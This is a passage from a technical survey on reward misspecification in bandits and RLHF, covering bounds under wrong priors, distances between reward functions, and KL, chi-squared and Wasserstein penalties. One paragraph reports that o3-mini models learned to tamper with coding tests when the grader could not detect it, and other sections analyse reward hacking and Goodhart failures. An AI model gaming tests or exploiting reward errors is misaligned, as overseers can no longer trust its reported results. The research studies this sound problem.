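Here $r$ is the reward, $P_x$ is the distribution of the next state, $\beta$ is the discount factor, and $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance with $d$ itself as the distance between states. This is the two-step formula for AW, repeated forever with discounting.

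Calo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics*, use this distance as a training loss. They point out that comparing how often two processes visit each state isn't enough, because a process that alternates between two states and one that picks between them at random both spend half their time in each. Their method used sampled transitions to compress a 25-state process made of five groups of equivalent states into five states, and recovered the groups. It also learned to imitate an expert in a five-state problem without seeing the expert's actions, and did better than two earlier methods when the expert acted partly at random. The method stores a number for every pair of transitions, or 8.1 billion numbers for two processes with 300 states each, which limits it to a few hundred states.

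## From beliefs about rewards to behavior

Often a learner doesn't know what its actions are worth and has to find out by trying them. The standard model of this problem is a *bandit*. At each of $H$ steps the learner picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a random reward whose mean depends only on the arm. A news site choosing which article to show a visitor faces roughly this problem. The learner's prior $P$ is a distribution over the possible combinations of mean rewards.

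*Thompson sampling* is a popular way to choose an arm. At each step, the learner draws one set of mean rewards from its current posterior and picks the arm with the highest mean reward in that draw. It therefore picks each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is best.

### Thompson sampling with the wrong prior

Suppose $P$ is the true prior but the learner uses $P'$, and let $B$ be the largest possible gap between the mean rewards of two arms. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove that this mistake changes the expected total reward by at most

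$$2H^2B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,P').$$

The bound doesn't depend on the number of arms. With 20 steps, $B=1$ and a TV error of 0.001, the loss is at most 0.8 out of a possible 20. At 500 steps the bound reaches 500, the most any learner could lose, so from that point it gives no information.

The posteriors from $P$ and $P'$ differ by at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P')$ on average, by the averaging argument for Bayes's rule. The learner's next action depends only on a draw from the posterior, so the distribution of that action changes by no more than this. Over $H$ steps, these changes add up to at most $2H\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,P')$ in the distribution of the whole history. Two histories can differ by $HB$ in total reward, which gives the other factor of $H$.

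Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight up to a constant. For some priors with $B=1$ and TV distance $\varepsilon$, the loss is close to $H^2\varepsilon/2$, provided there are many more arms than steps and $\varepsilon$ is far below $1/H$.

To see where the square comes from, suppose that one of a huge number of arms gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Another arm, the guide, gives a reward below 0.01, and the exact amount identifies the arm that gives 1. With probability 0.001, the guide instead gives 1 and every other arm gives 0. Thompson sampling only picks arms that might be best, so it tries the guide with probability about 0.001 at each step. Once it has, it earns 1 at every remaining step. A prior that leaves out the 0.001 chance is at TV distance 0.001 from the true prior, but a learner that starts from it never tries the guide. Over 100 steps, that learner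 earns about 4.8 less on average than one with the true prior, while the bound on this loss is 20.

A learner that computes the best policy for its prior would try the guide first under either prior, and earn about 99. It is also less sensitive to its prior in general. If rewards lie between 0 and $B$, its loss is at most $2HB\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,P')$, by the argument for hidden states in the section on acting. This bound has $H$ in place of $H^2$. Computing the best policy usually takes too much computation, which is one reason to use Thompson sampling.

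The quadratic bound doesn't cover every Bayesian algorithm. Simchowitz and colleagues describe a learner that always pulls a certain arm if its prior gives any probability to that arm being best, so moving a billionth of the prior's mass can change everything it does. Their theorem therefore covers only *$n$-Monte Carlo* algorithms. If the posterior given to such an algorithm changes by some amount in TV, the distribution of its next action changes by at most $n$ times that amount. The bound grows in proportion to $n$. Any algorithm that chooses its action using $n$ draws from the posterior qualifies, and Thompson sampling has $n=1$.

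For algorithms that look ahead, $n$ can be very large. One that simulates the next observation before choosing has $n=2{,}300$ with ten arms and ten draws at each of its two stages. The guarantee then rules out almost nothing, but in one of Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, look-ahead algorithms did substantially better than Thompson sampling.

### Why closeness in $W_1$ is not enough

An invented example shows that $W_1$ can't replace TV in these bounds. One of two arms pays 1 and the other pays 0, with each arm equally likely to be the one that pays. Before its only choice, the learner sees a reading, which is 0.50 if the left arm pays and 0.51 if the right arm does. The learner's prior has these readings swapped. Moving each reading by 0.01 turns the true prior into the learner's, so $W_1$ is 0.01, but the learner always picks the wrong arm and its expected payoff falls from 1 to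 0.

If we now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the reading, and the learner picks the arm its posterior favors, the expected payoff is 0.52 with the right prior and 0.48 with the wrong one, a loss of about 0.04. The learner is robust to the wrong prior because the noise removes nearly all the useful information from the reading. The smoothing bound for Gaussian noise gives the same loss.

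$W_1$ is also enough if the priors themselves are smooth. Suppose both are Gaussian, and each arm's mean reward has the same known standard deviation $\sigma_0$ and is independent of the others. The TV distance between the priors is then at most their $W_1$ distance divided by $\sigma_0$.

### Where the prior comes from

A site that has served many visitors can estimate the prior from earlier tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues show how many tasks this takes when rewards are yes-or-no and the arms have independent Beta priors, a common smooth family. For a TV error of $\varepsilon$, the number is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and, up to a logarithmic factor, to the square of the number of arms. To keep the quadratic bound at a fixed share of the total reward, $\varepsilon$ must shrink like $1/H$, so the number of earlier tasks must grow like $H^2$.

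If the arms' rewards are Gaussian with unknown correlations, the number of tasks grows with the fourth power of the number of arms, but learning the correlations can still be worthwhile. In a simulation with six arms and ten steps per task, a learner that had estimated them from 5,000 exploratory tasks did about as well as one that knew the true prior. A learner that estimated only the means leveled off at a much lower reward.

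In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) avoid an explicit prior by training a sequence model to predict each outcome from the earlier ones. The model generates the outcomes the learner hasn't seen, and the learner picks the arm that does best in the completed data. They bound the regret (the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm) in terms of the model's prediction loss on past data. If that loss is the usual log loss, its excess over the lowest achievable value is a KL divergence between distributions of whole sequences. This is convenient because training lowers the log loss directly, whereas the TV distance to an unknown prior cannot be measured from the data.

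The distance has to compare whole sequences. Cai and colleagues contrast a fair coin with a coin that always lands on the same side, unknown to the learner. Both give heads probability ½ on the next toss, but only the second coin's next toss reveals all the later ones. A learner that uses only the next-step forecast can't tell which arms are worth exploring, and its regret can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

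Over long horizons, a learner can recover from a bad prior if that prior gives the truth some probability. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) derives a lower bound on how often a learner plays worse arms while recovering, for algorithms that, like Thompson sampling, favor the arms most likely to be best. The bound grows with the logarithm of the prior odds in favor of the wrong answer. Bayes's rule suggests the same relationship, because each observation multiplies the odds by some factor. Overcoming odds of a million to one therefore takes about twice as many observations as overcoming odds of a thousand to one. In one dosing example, the bound is about 30 plays of a worse arm.

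Other measures of error may give milder bounds. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) outlines a result for a different algorithm but doesn't fully prove it. If every arm's prior mean is within $\varepsilon$ of its true mean, the loss due to this error would grow only like $H\varepsilon$.

### From a reward function to the best policy

Many systems learn a single reward function, the proxy, rather than a distribution over rewards, and optimize it as if it were the true reward. Let $e$ be the largest difference between the proxy and the true reward over all states and actions, and let $\beta$ again be the discount factor. Under any fixed policy, the totals from the two rewards differ by at most $e/(1-\beta)$. The highest achievable total therefore changes by at most the same amount, so it is a Lipschitz function of the reward.

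The best policy is less stable than the value it achieves. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that the best policy varies continuously with the reward as long as every state has a unique best action under all nearby rewards. With finitely many states and actions, if the best action always beats the runner-up by at least $g$ in long-run value, the best policy doesn't change at all while $2e/(1-\beta)<g$, where $e$ is the largest error in the reward and $\beta$ is the discount factor.

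If $m$ actions tie for best, continuity fails. Suppose the policy chooses among them uniformly. An arbitrarily small bonus for one of them makes it the only best action, so its probability jumps from $1/m$ to 1. The TV distance between the old and new action distributions is

$$\frac{m-1}{m},$$

which is ½ for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten. The jump is also large in $W_1$ unless the tied actions are close together. Ties are common in language models, since many wordings of an answer are equally good. Xu uses this result to explain why a small change to the reward, such as a bonus for a certain format or a penalty for length, can abruptly change a model's style.

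A jump of this kind need not cost much. The policy that is best for the proxy loses at most

$$\frac{2e}{1-\beta}$$

of true reward, because evaluating it with the wrong reward costs at most $e/(1-\beta)$, and so does evaluating the truly best policy. With $\beta=0.9$ and $e=0.01$ the loss is at most 0.2, even if the policy changes completely in every state. If the proxy is accurate everywhere, a small change to it can only move the policy between options that are almost equally good.

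Xu also applies the theory to serious failures. In one case, OpenAI trained versions of its o3-mini model on coding tasks. The models learned to tamper with the tests when the grader couldn't detect tampering, but not when it penalized tampering. The weak grader gave full reward to work that deserved none, so $e$ was as large as it could be, and the regret bound already allows a large loss in that case, with or without ties. Xu's result on incomplete rewards describes the case better than the discontinuity does. It gives conditions under which a policy that is optimal for the training reward falls short once the reward includes a missing component, such as honest work.

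Continuity of the policy still matters to people who have to predict or test a system's behavior. *Entropy regularization* restores it by adding $\alpha$ times the entropy of the action distribution, a measure of its randomness, to the reward at each step. The optimal policy then gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the action's long-run value including future entropy bonuses. Xu proves that a reward error of $e$ changes the action distribution in any state by at most

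$$\frac{e}{2\alpha(1-\beta)}$$

in TV.

A larger $\alpha$ also makes the policy take worse actions. Suppose the policy makes a single choice among a million responses, one worth 1 and the others 0. At $\alpha=0.05$ it picks the good response 99.8% of the time, and a reward error of 0.01 can change the policy by at most 0.1. Doubling $\alpha$ halves this limit to 0.05, but the policy then picks the good response only 2.2% of the time because there are so many others. A penalty for departing from a reference policy, the subject of the next section, also smooths the policy but doesn't favor all responses equally.

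### Average error and largest error

Developers rarely know the largest error of a learned reward. They fit a *reward model* to human judgments of sample responses and check its average error on more responses of the same kind.

Suppose half of all responses have a true reward of 0.9 and the rest have a true reward of 0. The reward model is exactly right except on one response in 10,000, which it scores 1 instead of 0. Its average error is 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 random responses has a 90% chance of finding no error at all. But a policy optimized without restriction produces only responses that score 1, so its true reward is 0 instead of 0.9.

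Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, show what connects the average error to the loss. Let $K$ be a number such that neither the policy optimized for the proxy nor the truly best policy ever visits any transition (a state, an action and the next state) more than $K$ times as often as it occurs in the data. The average error under either policy is then at most $K$ times the average error on the data, and the regret is at most

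$$\frac{2K}{1-\beta}\times\text{average error on the data}.$$

In the example, the optimized policy gives probability 1 to responses that make up 0.0001 of the data. So $K$ is 10,000 and the bound is 2, the same as the bound from the largest error.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, for any given data distribution that covers everything, a small enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any error threshold fixed in advance, however small, there are data distributions for which a reward model can meet the threshold and still lead to high regret. In the example, making the faulty responses ten times rarer makes the average error ten times smaller, but the optimized policy still produces them and its regret is just as high.

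One possible repair is to keep retraining the reward model for the responses the policy now produces. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this without new human judgments. It weights each old training example by how much more likely the response has become under the current policy. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. But weighting can't correct errors on responses missing from the training data, and in the example a sample of 1,000 probably contains none of the faulty responses.

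If the proxy and the true reward are both Lipschitz with constant $L$, a Wasserstein distance can replace $K$. The size of the error is then a Lipschitz function with constant at most $2L$, so moving from the data to the policy's own behavior raises its average by at most $2L\cdot W_1$. It follows that

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{2\cdot\text{average error}+4L\cdot W_1}{1-\beta},$$

where $W_1$ is the largest distance, over time steps, between the data and what either policy visits. Gleave and colleagues prove a more general version that combines $W_1$ with a ratio like $K$. The result remains useful when a policy follows a path to which continuous data give probability 0, so that no finite $K$ exists.

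Smoothness also makes errors easier to find, because a Lipschitz error can't be confined to a single point. Gleave and colleagues use this to show that the regret goes to 0 as the average error does, if the data have a density above some positive minimum and the policies' visits have densities too. In many dimensions, though, the average error may have to be extremely small before this result is useful. If the error can change at a rate of up to $2L=10$, an error of size 1 can fall to 0 within a distance of 0.1. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, such an error occupies less than a billionth of the volume.

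### Distances between reward functions

Even the largest difference between two reward functions can be a poor guide to how differently they rank policies. Doubling every reward can make this difference large without changing which policies are better. Swapping rewards of 0.001 and 0 between two actions changes each reward by only 0.001, but it reverses which action is better.

Two rewards can also look different because of *potential shaping*, which adds $\beta\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state. Along a path, these terms cancel except for $-\Phi$ at the starting state, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount.

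Gleave and colleagues designed the *EPIC* distance to ignore scale and shaping. It first replaces each reward function with a standard version that is the same for all shaped variants. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions over a chosen distribution of transitions, and sets

$$\mathrm{EPIC}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. They prove that the regret is at most $16K\lVert R\rVert_2/(1-\beta)$ times the EPIC distance, where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the root mean square of the true reward and $K$ compares the policies' visits with the chosen distribution. The distance doesn't depend on how actions lead to new states, so one measurement gives a bound for every environment with the same states and actions, as long as $K$ is finite there.

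Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that this bound compares the loss with the wrong quantity. In an environment where actions hardly matter, a small loss may be nearly everything a good policy could gain, yet $\lVert R\rVert_2$ can be large. They instead measure regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, and show that the EPIC distance doesn't bound it. The EPIC distance can also be positive for two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment.

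Their alternative, the *STARC* family of distances, applies to one environment at a time. A STARC distance ignores shaping, and it ignores how a reward is divided among the possible next states as long as the average for each state and action stays the same. It then rescales both rewards to size 1 and measures how far apart they are. Regret here is the relative true reward lost by switching from one policy to another that the proxy ranks at least as high. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the worst-case regret lies between two positive multiples of the STARC distance. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and any two distances that bound regret in this way differ by at most constant factors.

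The lower bound requires restricting the distance to one environment, because a distance that doesn't depend on the environment can't reflect when reward errors cause no regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that this happens if the next state is random whatever the agent does and the reward depends only on the state, since all policies then have the same expected return.

In Skalse and colleagues' test on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. The absolute values of the distances are harder to use. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all reward functions are about 0.5 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so a distance of 0.5 means that two rewards are unrelated. Estimating the distance from samples also adds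 error. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues' estimate was 0.90 for two rewards whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 for two opposite rewards, on a scale whose maximum is 2. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly.

The constant factors in the STARC theorem can also be large. Take the reward model that was wrong on one response in 10,000, and suppose there are exactly 10,000 responses. STARC lets the user choose how to measure the size of a reward function. Two natural choices are the root sum of squares and the largest absolute value.

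| Measure of the reward error | Value in the example | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.0001 | 1 |
| EPIC | 0.011 | 1 |
| STARC, root sum of squares | 0.011 | 1 |
| STARC, largest value | 1 | 1 |
| Largest error | 1 | 1 |

The optimized policy loses 0.9, the maximum possible. EPIC's regret bound allows for this, but it also allows a loss of about 1,100. The two STARC distances differ by a factor of 90, and the gap widens as the number of responses grows. The version based on the largest value correctly indicates the danger, but a developer can compute it only by finding the faulty response. In the random environments, measuring size by the sum of absolute values predicted regret best, with a correlation of 0.873. That result may not apply here, because random rewards differ a little everywhere, while the faulty reward model differs enormously in one place.

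## Keeping an optimized policy close to a reference policy

A policy optimized for a learned reward may favor responses that the reward model scores too highly. Developers usually guard against this by penalizing the policy for moving away from the one whose responses they used to test the reward model.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a standard way to fit language models to people's preferences. It starts from a model trained on example answers, the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model $\hat r$, the proxy, to their choices. Most theory assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability $1/(1+e^{r(b)-r(a)})$, where $r$ is the true reward. The developers then look for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

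$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\hat r-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training software usually gives the reward at the end of the response and subtracts a penalty at every token. The penalty is $\alpha$ times the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that token. On average, these log ratios add up to the KL divergence for the whole response.

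The best policy for this objective gives response $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\alpha}$.

### Large proxy rewards at a small KL divergence

Suppose that under the reference policy, the proxy reward exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ for every $x\ge1$, so its mean is 1.5. Now suppose a new policy produces rewards above 10,000 with probability 0.001 instead of one in a trillion, but leaves relative probabilities unchanged among rewards above 10,000 and among the rest. The first row of the table shows the result, and the other rows show the results for higher thresholds.

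| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Rise in mean proxy reward | KL | TV | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | $10^{-3}$ | 15 | 0.020 | $10^{-3}$ | $10^6$ |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-5}$ | 15 | 0.0003 | $10^{-5}$ | $10^8$ |
| $10^8$ | $10^{-6}$ | 150 | 0.00004 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{12}$ |

In the first row, the high rewards become a billion times more likely. KL multiplies the logarithm of that ratio, about 21, by the new probability of 0.001. Chi-squared multiplies the ratio itself by 0.001.

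A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every $t>0$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any number $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, some policy has a mean proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\varepsilon$. The penalized objective therefore has no upper limit, however large $\alpha$ is. Their paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, also proves this result for language models that write token by token.

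If the proxy reward has light tails under the reference policy, a small KL divergence from that policy allows only a small rise in the mean reward. Suppose the reward exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$ under the reference policy, so that its mean is 1. A policy that raises the probability of exceeding 10,000 to 0.001 raises the mean by about 10, but its KL divergence is also about 10. No policy with the same mean has a KL divergence below 7.6.

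If true quality lies between 0 and 1, the policy in the first row can change average quality by at most 0.001, the TV distance. The proxy shows a huge improvement where there is almost none. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The name is a little strong for bounded quality, since a small KL divergence also prevents quality from falling much. But if the harm from a bad response is also heavy-tailed, average harm can rise without limit even when the KL divergence is small.

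Kwa and colleagues also give conditions under which optimizing the proxy works. If the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, the true reward and the error are both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as $\alpha$ goes to 0. The factor $e^{\hat r/\alpha}$ splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error, and because the two are independent, the policy favors high true rewards as strongly as if there were no error. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice.

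### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, to see whether real rewards are heavy-tailed. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and so did the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous.

Samples of this size can't reveal events with a probability of one in a trillion, so the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The highest-scoring string they found was so improbable under the chat model that a policy using it for 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from that model, while gaining only about 0.026 in average reward. This is fair evidence that these two models were light-tailed in 2024. It is weaker evidence about their errors, and it provides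 little evidence about newer reward models or policies trained to exploit them.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to find token strings that a newer reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, would overrate. Under a KL penalty, training made the upper tail of the scores heavier than that of a normal distribution. A second reward model, not used in training, scored the responses higher at first and then lower. The attack was easier than usual because the reward model was given only the response, not the prompt. Still, the result suggests that the scores of ordinary responses don't determine how heavy the tail will be for a policy that searches for high scores.

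### Chi-squared penalties

A bounded reward can't produce the heavy-tail failure, but the KL penalty may still be too weak. In the previous section's example, half of the responses are worth 0.9, and the reward model gives one worthless response in 10,000 a score of 1. The table shows the true reward of the optimal policy in this example under each penalty.

| Weight $\alpha$ | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
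|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

With either penalty, a weight of 0.1 gives a true reward of at least 0.85, but KL needs much more careful tuning. Reaching that reward requires a weight between 0.018 and 0.32 with KL, and between 0.00009 and 0.25 with chi-squared.

The KL penalty lets a response's probability grow exponentially with its reward. Under a chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by $(\hat r-c)/(2\alpha)$, or by 0 if that is negative, where $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This factor grows only linearly with the reward.

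A short argument turns this into a guarantee. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root mean square error of the reward model on the reference policy's responses, and let

$$C(\pi)=1+\chi^2(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$. A penalty of $\alpha C(\pi)$ offsets this almost completely, because $\varepsilon\sqrt C-\alpha C$ is never above $\varepsilon^2/(4\alpha)$. The optimized policy therefore falls short of any other policy $\pi^*$ by at most

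$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}+\alpha C(\pi^*)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\alpha},$$

which is $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}$ at the best $\alpha$. In the example, $\varepsilon=0.01$. A policy that produces only the good responses has $C=2$, so the loss relative to it is at most 0.028.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to learning from a fixed set of comparisons. It starts from *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. Under the KL penalty, the optimal policy satisfies $\hat r=\alpha\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, so DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and fits the policy directly to people's choices. The paper's method, χPO, replaces the log ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, which amounts to using a chi-squared and a KL penalty together.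 The KL part is necessary because under a chi-squared penalty alone, the optimal policy can give a response probability 0, and then we can't work out that response's reward from the policy.

With $n$ comparisons and a well-chosen $\alpha$, χPO's loss relative to any $\pi^*$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C(\pi^*)/n}$, up to logarithms. The data therefore only need to cover one good policy. For methods like DPO, the number of comparisons needed depends on the policy the data cover worst. The theorem assumes that the policies under consideration include the optimal one for the combined penalty. Its constant contains $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the true reward. This is about 22,000 for $R=5$, so the theorem is a poor guide to how much data to collect.

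Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a response A that has reward ½ and reference probability ½. Responses B and C each have reference probability $1/(2n)$. One of them has reward 1, and the other has reward 0, as do all remaining responses. About 14% of the time, none of the $n$ comparisons includes B or C, so the data can't show which one has reward 1. Suppose $n=10{,}000$ and the learner wrongly picks C. With a KL penalty of weight 0.05, the expected reward is then 0.34 lower than from always answering A. With weight 0.11 it is only 0.01 lower, so a well-tuned KL penalty works well here. Their more elaborate example shows that sometimes no weight is good enough.

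They also tested both methods on summarizing online posts with a 1-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o judged the summaries. The table shows how often each method's summaries beat a baseline.

| Weight $\alpha$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods perform about equally well at their best settings, but χPO degrades much less when the weight is too small or training goes on too long.

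The guarantee depends on the Bradley–Terry model. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no single reward function can represent these preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that for general preferences, covering one good policy isn't enough for any algorithm, however many comparisons it has.

The chi-squared bound can also fail for heavy-tailed rewards, because it requires the reward to have a finite variance. Suppose the reward exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-1.5}$, which gives a mean of 3 and an infinite variance. Raising the probability of exceeding $10^{10}$ from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-9}$ then raises the mean by 30, but the chi-squared divergence is only 0.001.

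Zhang and colleagues study penalties based on the *Rényi divergences*, a family that includes KL at order 1 and $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at order 2. Higher orders give more weight to large ratios between the two policies' probabilities. They prove that for any order above 1, a fixed divergence limits the rise in the proxy reward if the reward's tail shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ (up to scale) for some $\theta>0$. This includes some heavy tails, because $\theta$ can be less than 1.

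One experiment made the tail heavier by raising the size of each proxy reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10. Under KL, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as training went on. Under Rényi divergences of orders 2 to 10, it rose and leveled off. The penalty weight was 1 in every run, and the Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises. The higher orders therefore penalized the policy more, which may explain part of their advantage.

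A simpler way to limit chi-squared is to draw $n$ responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. This makes $C$ at most $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about 50 for $n=100$. In the first heavy-tailed example, the best of 100 responses has a mean proxy reward of 6.3, below the chi-squared bound of 7.6.

### Penalties on the states a policy visits

An ordinary chatbot answer can be treated as a single choice. In longer tasks, early actions affect which situations come later, so many small changes can lead a policy into unfamiliar states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore penalizes changes in the distribution $\mu_\pi$ of the states and actions that a policy visits, with later steps discounted.

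They call a reward function a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward under some base policy. In one of their traffic simulations, the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. Under normal driving, commutes are shorter when the average speed is higher. But a policy optimized for speed blocks the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic flowing freely while the cars on the ramps never reach their destinations.

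Let $G$ be the rise in true reward over the base policy and $\hat G$ the rise in the proxy, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G\ge\frac1\rho\left(\hat G-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\Vert\mu_{\mathrm{base}})}\right).$$

A short proof uses the fact that, once both rewards are standardized, the proxy equals $\rho$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder with variance 1. By the Chapman–Robbins bound, switching to the new policy raises the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

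Suppose $\rho=0.5$ in a task with a single choice. A policy that favors each response in proportion to how far its proxy reward is above average can raise the proxy reward by half a standard deviation at a chi-squared divergence of 0.25, provided no response's proxy reward is more than two standard deviations below average. The theorem then guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.13 standard deviations, and the actual rise is 0.25. In longer tasks there may be no policy with the required distribution of visits, and Laidlaw and colleagues explain that an improvement is hard to guarantee in general.

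They also prove that almost none of the penalties that depend only on action probabilities can give a lower bound of this kind. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy includes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true reward in three environments (in thousands for traffic and glucose).

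| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |

For glucose, nearly all of the gain comes from penalizing visits instead of actions, and the choice between KL and chi-squared matters little. In a language-model test, where penalizing visits is equivalent to penalizing actions, chi-squared reached 16.94 and KL 16.81, a gap smaller than the 0.27 by which KL's results varied between runs. For these figures, Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to find the best weight for each method, which a developer who knows only the proxy can't do. The theorem suggests a weight, but that weight depends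 on the unknown correlation. Distributions of visits are also harder to compare than action probabilities, so their method trains a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart.

### Wasserstein penalties

KL, TV and chi-squared don't depend on what tokens mean. If the reference policy would write "cat", they can penalize a switch to "kitten" as much as a switch to "table". *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with a Wasserstein distance between the two policies' next-token distributions. Each token has an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The Wasserstein distance weights any probability moved from token $i$ to token $j$ by $C_{ij}$, the distance between their embeddings.

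Computing the exact distance at every token would be too slow, so Na and colleagues use a smoothed version that favors spread-out couplings. Let $K$ be the matrix with entries $e^{-\lambda C_{ij}}$, with $\lambda=100$. The *Sinkhorn algorithm* looks for positive vectors $u$ and $v$ such that the matrix with entries $u_iK_{ij}v_j$ is a coupling of the two distributions. It starts with all entries equal to 1 and alternates between two steps:

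$$u_i\leftarrow\frac{\pi(i)}{(Kv)_i},\qquad v_j\leftarrow\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(j)}{(K^\top u)_j}.$$

The first corrects the row sums, and the second corrects the column sums. After ten rounds, the penalty for token $i$ is proportional to $\tfrac1\lambda\log u_i$. (The paper prints this with a minus sign, which would reward the policy for moving away from the reference.) To save time, the method keeps only each token's 512 nearest neighbors and the 128 most likely tokens under each policy. Each training step then takes 2.5% longer than with KL.

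Na and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with each penalty and had GPT-4 compare the responses. The table shows how often each penalty's responses beat those from the KL penalty.

| Penalty | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 60.8% | 61.6% |
| Chi-squared | 54.0% | 34.4% |
| TV | 5.2% | 37.6% |

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the Wasserstein penalty won only 53.2% of comparisons on summaries. Each figure for the smaller model comes from five rounds of 50 prompts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Running the Sinkhorn algorithm for 30 iterations instead of 10 should compute the distance more accurately, but the win rate on summaries fell to 53.6%. These results leave unclear how much of the gain comes from the distance itself.

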